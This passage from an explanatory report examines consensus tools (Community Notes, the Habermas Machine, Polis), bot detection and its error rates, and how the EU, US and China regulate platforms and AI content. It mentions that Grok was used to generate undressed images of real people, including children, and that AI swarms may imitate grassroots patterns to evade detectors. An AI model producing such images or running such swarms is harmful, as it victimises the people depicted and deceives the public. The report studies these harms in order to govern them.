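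A different problem comes from describing each rater's viewpoint along a single dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting, which means treating chance patterns in the data as real. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second dimension barely improved the predictions, but that was in the United States, where one political division dominates. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as party, the software might look for agreement across the wrong division. Two rival parties from the same ethnic majority could both approve a misleading note about a minority, and the software would count this as agreement between opponents.

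*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommends that Meta initially leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the expansion. It also recommends extreme caution in places where a single axis can't capture the divisions that drive violence.

Even with honest raters and the right viewpoints, the formula measures agreement and doesn't check facts. Displayed notes still seem to be quite accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. The larger problem is probably that accurate notes don't appear when one side won't accept them. In R Street's data, X displayed only 5.7% of human-written notes on politics, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. The rate for AI-written political notes was higher, at 15.8%,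 perhaps because they use more neutral language.

### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes selects from existing texts, while an AI mediator can write a new one that a group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built such a mediator at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion.

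It works with small groups, typically of about five people, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age:

1. Each person writes down an opinion privately.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to find the most promising ones.
4. The participants rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
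5. The language model uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants vote again.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time over one from a human mediator who worked from the same opinions. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The main findings also held in a virtual citizens' assembly with members chosen to resemble the British population.

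A 56% preference is a modest win over the human mediators, who were not professionals. A professional can notice that someone has gone quiet, or ask what a person means. The machine's stronger advantage is that it can read every opinion and draft a statement within minutes for any number of groups.

The voting rule favours a draft that would beat each of the others in a one-to-one vote, so in a group of five, three people can choose a statement that the other two dislike. Community Notes would be more likely to block that statement if the two held a different viewpoint. The Habermas Machine relies on the round of criticism to protect minorities. Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording of the statements and found that successful ones included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. But a statement can mention an objection and still weaken it. For example, the view that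 a policy is unjust may become a line that the group "recognises concerns about fairness".

The machine also doesn't check facts. If all five people wrongly believe that a water supply is contaminated, a mediator that works as intended will write a clear statement saying so.

### Later tests on X

Two later projects applied similar ideas to Community Notes. One, Supernotes, used a language model to combine several proposed notes into new candidates, and another model to predict which candidate a varied group of raters would find most helpful. De, Bakker and colleagues reported in 2025 that recruited participants preferred the resulting note to the best existing one about three quarters of the time. But these participants had agreed to read and compare notes, which busy volunteers on X may not do.

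The other project, "collaborative notes", has run on X itself since February 2026. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 19,146 versions of notes from the first three months. Suggestions that corrected facts or added context were the most likely to get into the next version. The notes became more helpful, especially after suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim.

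Yet X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, and reaching a verdict on them took longer. De and colleagues identify a shortage of raters as one of the main reasons. Each new version counts as a new note, so volunteers have to return and rate it again, whereas researchers in the Habermas Machine experiments paid people to stay for every round. The collaborative notes also mostly concerned posts that had attracted no other notes, which may be harder to correct.

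### Polis

Polis is an open-source tool for finding agreement among thousands of people. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which prevents arguments. Someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one.

The software arranges participants on a map according to their votes, so people who voted alike are close together, and divides them into opinion groups. As Wojcik and colleagues note, it then promotes statements that have support across the groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the measure it uses. With two groups, and leaving out a small correction for statements with few votes, it is:

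consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 800 people in group A and 200 in group B discuss a ride-hailing app.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban the app" | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| "Require insurance" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Polis ranks insurance first, although a majority vote would put the ban first. Polis multiplies the two groups' shares, so a low share in either group lowers the score, whatever the groups' sizes. Community Notes reaches a similar result by placing people along a line instead of sorting them into groups.

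This protects a minority only if the software puts it in a group of its own. If 20 disabled passengers vote like everybody else except on wheelchair access, Polis will probably place them in one of the large groups, where their objection will hardly affect the score.

### How Taiwan used it

The best-known use of Polis is in vTaiwan, a process that volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology movement developed with the government. In 2015, participants used it to discuss Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis, and split into camps for and against the company. As they wrote new statements to win support from the other camp, they found common ground on safety, insurance and proper licensing. Participants overwhelmingly supported a statement that the government should use the occasion to make taxis as good as Uber.

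Officials, taxi representatives and Uber then discussed these points at a public meeting, and the government used them in new rules for app-based taxis. Polis had helped identify what the public could accept, but it couldn't make a company agree, and the conflict continued. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later with licensed rental-car companies.

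Low turnout is a serious weakness. About 450 people took part in a vTaiwan discussion of online alcohol sales in 2016, in a country of more than 23 million. Because they chose to take part, even unanimous agreement among them could be a poor guide to public opinion. This matters more if officials treat the percentages as a poll than if they use Polis to look for proposals they hadn't considered. The government also didn't have to act on the results, which gave busy people less reason to join.

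Language models make it easier to handle a large discussion. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask city and county residents what they wanted over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, which is a high turnout for a local consultation but a small part of a county of roughly 140,000. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise about 4,000 ideas, more than half of which won at least 80% agreement. A model's summary can drop an unusual idea that the voting data had preserved, so officials need to be able to check the summary against the original statements.

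Agreement on Polis, as on Community Notes, doesn't make a claim true. Polis is better suited to questions about what a community should do, such as how to regulate taxis, than to factual questions, such as whether its water is safe.

### Bots that act partly at random

Software can also help a group agree without reading or writing anything. The slightly random bots in Tsvetkova's review did this in an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They recruited 4,000 people for a game on networks of 20 players. Each player had to choose a colour different from those of all their neighbours, and could see only their neighbours' choices. In some networks, three of the players were bots.

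Randomness helps because a group can get stuck when everybody makes sensible choices. Suppose four players in a line each choose one of two colours, and they pick red, blue, blue, red. The middle two clash. If either switches to red, they will clash with their other neighbour instead, so neither has a clear reason to switch. Now suppose the first player is a bot that switches to blue at random. The second player now clashes with both neighbours and has a good reason to choose red. The line becomes blue, red, blue, red, and no neighbours clash.

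Bots that chose at random about 10% of the time and held central positions cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. They helped most in the harder games. Bots that never chose at random helped less, and bots that did so too often created new clashes.

Research on more humanlike software doesn't yet support this. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly, so mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups. Language models also learn from what people have done, and they tend to produce likely answers, whereas Shirado and Christakis's bots helped by occasionally making unlikely choices. A language model can be set to choose more randomly, but a random claim in a discussion of the water supply could do much more harm than a random colour, which delays the group by only a few seconds.

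## How can social machines be checked and governed?

Outsiders can reproduce Community Notes decisions, but they can't check most other parts of a social network this way. They have to infer what a feed, a chatbot or a group of accounts is doing from whatever data they can collect, and regulators can't enforce much without that evidence.

### What outsiders can observe

The simplest way to study a platform is to get data from the company. For years, researchers downloaded posts in bulk through an API, which lets programs request data. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce for which Boutopoulou works concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes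 final report on improving access to social media data*).

Company data usually covers what people posted and how others reacted, but rarely which posts each person saw, so researchers can learn little from it about how posts are ranked. They also have to trust the company to supply complete records. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, after an Italian academic noticed that the figures didn't match a report the company had published.

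Researchers can audit a platform without the company's cooperation by opening test accounts, making each one follow a script and recording what the platform recommends. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 such tests. Accounts that had watched Republican videos got about 12% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that had watched Democratic videos. The method makes fair comparisons easy because two accounts can differ in a single respect. But test accounts have no friends or years of history, and they can't show how recommendations affect people's opinions.

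Real users can donate data to researchers by installing a browser extension that records their feed, as in several of the ranking experiments, or by sharing their own records, which EU law entitles them to download. Researchers can then combine what people saw with their survey answers. The main weakness is that volunteers differ from other users, and the people with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Browser extensions also capture little of what people see on their phones, and donated feeds contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part.

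Simulations can test changes that platforms would be unlikely to allow. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a small network of language models that could post, repost and follow each other. The network had no engagement ranking, but it still developed partisan clusters, a small elite with most of the attention, and an advantage for extreme voices. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage for extreme voices. This suggests that ranking isn't the only cause of these problems. However, the models were trained partly on text from ranked platforms, so their behavior may reflect some of the effects of ranking.

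Schroeder and colleagues want to use simulations to test software that detects AI swarms. Researchers would copy a platform's pattern of connections, posting rhythm and ranking, release AI agents into the copy and check whether the software detects them. Defenders can't watch a real operator's agents make decisions, so watching simulated ones may be the best alternative. The simulations will still miss any tactic that neither the researchers nor their agents come up with.

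Investigators learn the most about influence operations by combining evidence from inside and outside the platforms. DiResta, who used to do this work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that platforms can see the network addresses, devices and login patterns behind their own accounts, while outside researchers can follow an operation from one platform to another. Twitter might learn from the technical signals that a network operated from China, but it couldn't always tell from them who ran the network or whether the government had ordered it.

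### Why bot detectors accuse so many people

Many claims about bots depend on software that classifies accounts by their behaviour. When few accounts are bots, such software can classify nearly every account correctly and still be wrong about half of those it flags.

Suppose a network has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, and a detector is right about 95% of the bots and 95% of the people. It flags 47,500 of the 50,000 bots. It also flags 5% of the 950,000 people, which is another 47,500. An account that the detector flags is therefore as likely to belong to a person as to a bot. The result depends heavily on how common bots are:

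| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 40,000 | 83% |

In the 5% case, a researcher who just counted flags would report that 9.5% of accounts were bots, almost twice the true share. The correction for detectors of AI text would fix this estimate if the error rates were known. But it couldn't identify which flagged accounts belonged to people, so a detector accurate enough to estimate a total may be far too inaccurate for suspending accounts. For 95% of its flags to be correct while it still caught 95% of the bots, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.26% of people.

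A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another detector with the same accuracy, applied to the 95,000 flagged accounts, would then flag 45,125 bots and only 2,375 people. But two detectors based on similar behaviour will often misclassify the same people, such as the supersharers who retweeted by hand all day. Error rates measured on old bots are also a poor guide to how well detectors identify accounts run by newer language models.

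### Risk assessment under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most ambitious attempt to open platforms to outside checks. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of services covered in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI services.

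Every year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections and fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. Independent auditors then check their compliance. The companies write the assessments themselves, so their usefulness depends heavily on what the companies choose to include.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but now consider it across all kinds of harm. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It wasn't clear how many AI-generated videos TikTok had missed, so nobody can tell whether 75.7 million is a good result.

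The clearest failure concerns Grok, which X users could get to edit photographs so that people, including children, appeared undressed in late 2025 and early 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. Vergnolle read three of X's annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok as a risk, although it was built into the platform. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that the report mostly discusses images made elsewhere.

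A company can also identify a risk year after year without doing enough about it. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the Commission can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

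The European Commission is also investigating feed ranking. In November, it preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breaks the law because of a "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). A final decision would test whether a regulator can hold a company responsible for the effects of its ranking over many sessions, even if each video is lawful.

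### Researcher access and the case against X

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), eligible researchers can ask for data that is already public. To get internal data, they must become "vetted researchers". According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access for researchers* (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

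A national regulator examines each request for a platform's data before sending it to the platform, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets.

The process for requesting data has been slow. One team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and got an answer on 19 February 2026. The Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven grounds, partly because the team hadn't proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). Two members had taken part in a pilot of the process, so inexperience is probably not the whole explanation. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none of the requests had yet led to access to data (Brandstätter, *First research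 requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

Even after a request for data is approved, it may be unclear what researchers will receive, because the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to offer mainly anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. A table of average viewing times would be of little use to a researcher studying how a feed led particular people from fitness videos to extreme dieting.

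The European Commission took about two years to fine X for breaking the Digital Services Act. It opened its investigation in December 2023, sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management*). It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users into thinking that X had verified the accounts, that its advertising archive lacked essential information, and that it restricted researchers' access to public data (Digital Watch, *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*).

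In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the archive and give eligible researchers free access to public data. X also agreed to stop banning these researchers from scraping (automatically collecting posts from its pages). The board of national regulators had judged the overall plan insufficient because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must consider. X has six months to carry out the plan (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027, more than three years after the investigation began.

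X has asked an EU court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In January 2026, the Commission began a separate investigation of Grok, which is still open, and extended its older investigation to cover X's new Grok-based ranking (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

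### Marking AI content under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the AI systems themselves. Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can read. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed it.

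These duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, except that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). A ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on 2 December, iMagazine reported in *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

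The rules leave large gaps. If a resident uses a chatbot to write a post about the town's tap water, the chatbot's provider has to mark the text, but the resident doesn't have to disclose anything, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. A campaign group can avoid labelling a similar text by having someone review it and take editorial responsibility. This exception makes sense for a newspaper that checks its articles, but outsiders can't easily tell how much time a reviewer spent on a text.

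Marks also have to survive after publication. Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in text from its newer Claude models worldwide, but acknowledges that text without one may still be AI-generated. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, points out that the law is almost impossible to enforce against someone who runs a modified open-weight model on a private computer, or against a foreign intelligence service. The law will therefore reveal more about ordinary users of well-known products than about the people who most want to deceive.

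### American law

Without a federal law on AI in election campaigns, American officials have applied older ones. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so calls that use one generally require the recipient's consent. It also fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the caller's number. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI advertisements, saying that the ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate already covers AI.

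Another old law bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own advertisements, so a television station that recognises a deepfake in one generally has to show it anyway. The law doesn't cover advertisements by outside groups. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers some of the worst harm to candidates, but it doesn't cover fake speeches.

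Most state laws on AI in political advertising require a disclaimer, while some prohibit certain deepfakes shortly before an election. The prohibitions are hard to defend in court because the First Amendment protects a lot of false political speech. California banned deceptive AI content about candidates in the months before an election, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement, sued. A federal judge struck down the ban in August 2025. The law had allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen.

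The same judge struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. States can therefore more easily require an advertisement's sponsor to include a modest disclaimer than make platforms decide what is deceptive.

Ranking has some constitutional protection too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed as expression. The Court did not decide whether this applies to ranking that responds only to users' behaviour. A US case like the EU's against TikTok's feed might depend on that question.

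The US government has also closed offices that might have helped enforce any rules. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, lost its authority in December 2024, and its successor closed in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February 2025. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, largely ended its election work in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations. It had published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns since 2019, according to DiResta.

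Supporters of the closures say that these bodies helped the government censor Americans. DiResta, who helped run one of the accused projects during the 2020 election, says the Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The project thought nine were worth passing to platforms, which made their own decisions. DiResta has an interest in the dispute, but the documents are public and give little support to the claim of large-scale censorship. Even so, a tip from a government can put pressure on a company that is free to ignore it.

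### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling AI content took effect on 1 September 2025 and place more duties on platforms. Companies that generate content must add hidden labels to the file's data and, for many kinds of content, labels that people can see or hear. When a user uploads a file, the platform must check for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user says that AI made the file, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it marks the file as suspected of being AI-generated.

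| Law | Who must mark AI content | Must platforms look for the marks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of AI systems | No |
| China's 2025 rules | Providers, and users must declare it | Yes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large providers, for images, video and sound | Yes, from January 2027 |

The last column matters because platforms have often stripped content credentials from uploads. A company can comply fully with the EU AI Act and still produce a video that loses its mark when somebody posts it. The DSA partly fills this gap by listing deepfake labels among the measures the largest platforms can use to reduce risks.

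China's approach carries greater risks for users. People there generally have to register with platforms under their real identity. A provider may supply a file without a visible label if a user requests it, but must keep a record of it for at least six months. Records that can be used to identify a fraudster could also be used to identify someone who made an AI satire of an official. The rules also don't address deception by the state.

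### Judging coordination instead of truth

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Platforms would then not have to decide whether a claim was true, which helps in cases like the suspected Chinese accounts that complained about data centres, because many of their arguments weren't obviously false. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues explain that the EU already uses a similar idea for foreign interference, looking at patterns of coordinated manipulation as well as the truth of individual posts.

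Suppose two accounts each share 10 of the 1,000 links in circulation. If they choose independently and at random, they will have on average 0.1 links in common (10 × 10/1,000). If they share eight of the same links within minutes, they are probably connected. But a network of a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence with odds of one in a billion would still happen about 500 times. People also don't choose links at random. Members of a union, for example, may all post the same message an hour after their leaders ask them to.

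Detectors that look for copied text or simultaneous posting will flag some protest movements and miss an AI swarm that varies its wording and timing. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots campaigns. The researchers aim to make manipulation harder to carry out and easier to discover, since they don't think any detector can prevent it. They also want companies to tell people when they flag an account and provide a way to correct mistakes.

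Platforms have little commercial reason to look for coordinated fake accounts voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Yet a government with the power to make them do so could label its opponents' campaigns as coordinated and punish platforms that host them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest threatening platforms' revenue instead, for example by excluding those that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. Someone would still have the power to decide which platforms comply. Until error rates are much better known, it seems better to use evidence of coordination as a reason to investigate a group of accounts than to suspend them automatically.

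### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Another proposal would limit each person to one account, or a few, on a platform. A bot farm with 200,000 accounts would then need thousands of real people. The obvious way to enforce the limit is to collect everyone's identity documents. South Korea tried a similar approach from 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, finding no clear sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

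Cryptography can in principle separate proof from identity:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, and puts one on that person's phone.
2. When the person joins a platform, the phone combines the credential with the platform's name to calculate a code.
3. The phone proves mathematically that the code comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one.

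Each person gets one fixed code per platform, so the platform can easily refuse a second account. A person's codes differ between platforms, so companies can't use them to link that person's accounts.

This protects anonymity much better than a copy of a passport. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks raise privacy risks and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. People can also rent out their credentials or let an AI write for them. A government that issues credentials could refuse them to dissidents, or create thousands for its own propagandists.

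Age checks are making the issue more urgent. Almost a dozen countries have banned young people from social media since late 2025, according to MediaWell, which collects research on technology and information. The European Data Protection Board advises platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and says the DSA's rules on protecting minors don't by themselves justify storing a user's age permanently (EDPB, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). The same caution would apply to proof of personhood.

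An optional badge for verified people seems less risky than requiring verification. It would let readers give verified accounts more weight and leave everyone else free to speak, though ranking systems might gradually hide unverified people. X's checkmarks show that a badge can badly mislead readers if the company sells it without checking anything.

### Letting users choose the ranking

The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, meaning that it doesn't rank posts using personal data about the user. The EDPB says that platforms should present both kinds of feed equally, respect the user's choice and stop collecting data for profiling while the feed without it is active. Companies don't always make the choice easy. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands keep their choice of feed when they close and reopen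 its apps.

This is the least intrusive proposal because nobody has to judge speech or check identities, but platforms would lose some engagement and advertising revenue. The experiments with chronological feeds also give little reason to expect large effects on polarisation, and people who are content with angry posts can keep their current feed.

Users' choice of how their feed is ranked would matter more if outside organisations could offer their own rankings, such as bridging-based ones. But this creates a privacy problem, because an outside company needs to read a feed to rank it, including posts that friends shared only with a small group. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an outside app collected data from tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it. Ranking on the user's device would reduce the risk, though a phone can run only fairly small models without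 draining its battery.

### Independent monitoring

Schroeder and colleagues also want an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence about influence operations and publish verified reports. It could not punish anyone, but regulators could use its reports when deciding whether to act.

Such a body could correct exaggerated claims as well as expose real operations. In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterm elections. According to DiResta, 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets (84%) got no likes. Without that analysis, a headline about six foreign networks and 700,000 tweets would have sounded much more alarming.

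The fate of the American bodies shows how vulnerable this arrangement is. A monitor that depends on one government can lose its money after an election, and one that depends on platforms can lose its data. It may also investigate only the foreign enemies of whoever pays for it, although domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading claims. It would help if several countries funded the monitor and it published all its methods. A hostile government could still accuse it of censorship, and its access to private data would make it a target for hackers and spies.

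Independent monitoring probably deserves priority among these proposals because the others depend on it. If only the platform can see the results, nobody else can tell whether a coordination detector flags too many innocent people, or whether verification has driven away more dissidents than bots.

### Questions that studies could answer

The rules rest on assumptions that researchers could test:

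- **How many marks survive?** Researchers could generate several thousand texts, images and videos with systems that mark their output, post them on every large platform and check a day later how many copies still have a readable mark.
- **Do labels make unlabelled fakes more believable?** An experiment could randomly vary how many of the AI-generated posts in people's feeds carry labels, then ask participants to judge fakes without them.
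- **How often do detectors mistake a real campaign for a coordinated operation?** Researchers could mix data from past takedowns with posts by unions, churches and protest groups whose members they have verified, and measure the error rate separately for each language.
- **Do people want a feed without profiling?** A platform could show randomly chosen users the two options with equal prominence, then compare how many choose each one and how many still use it six months later.
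- **Does proof of personhood exclude more people than bots?** A platform could introduce it in randomly chosen regions, track the black-market price of fake accounts and survey people who stopped posting about their reasons.
- **Do outsiders find risks that companies miss?** Once vetted researchers have data, a panel could compare their findings with the company's assessment for the same year, rating the severity of each risk without knowing who reported it.
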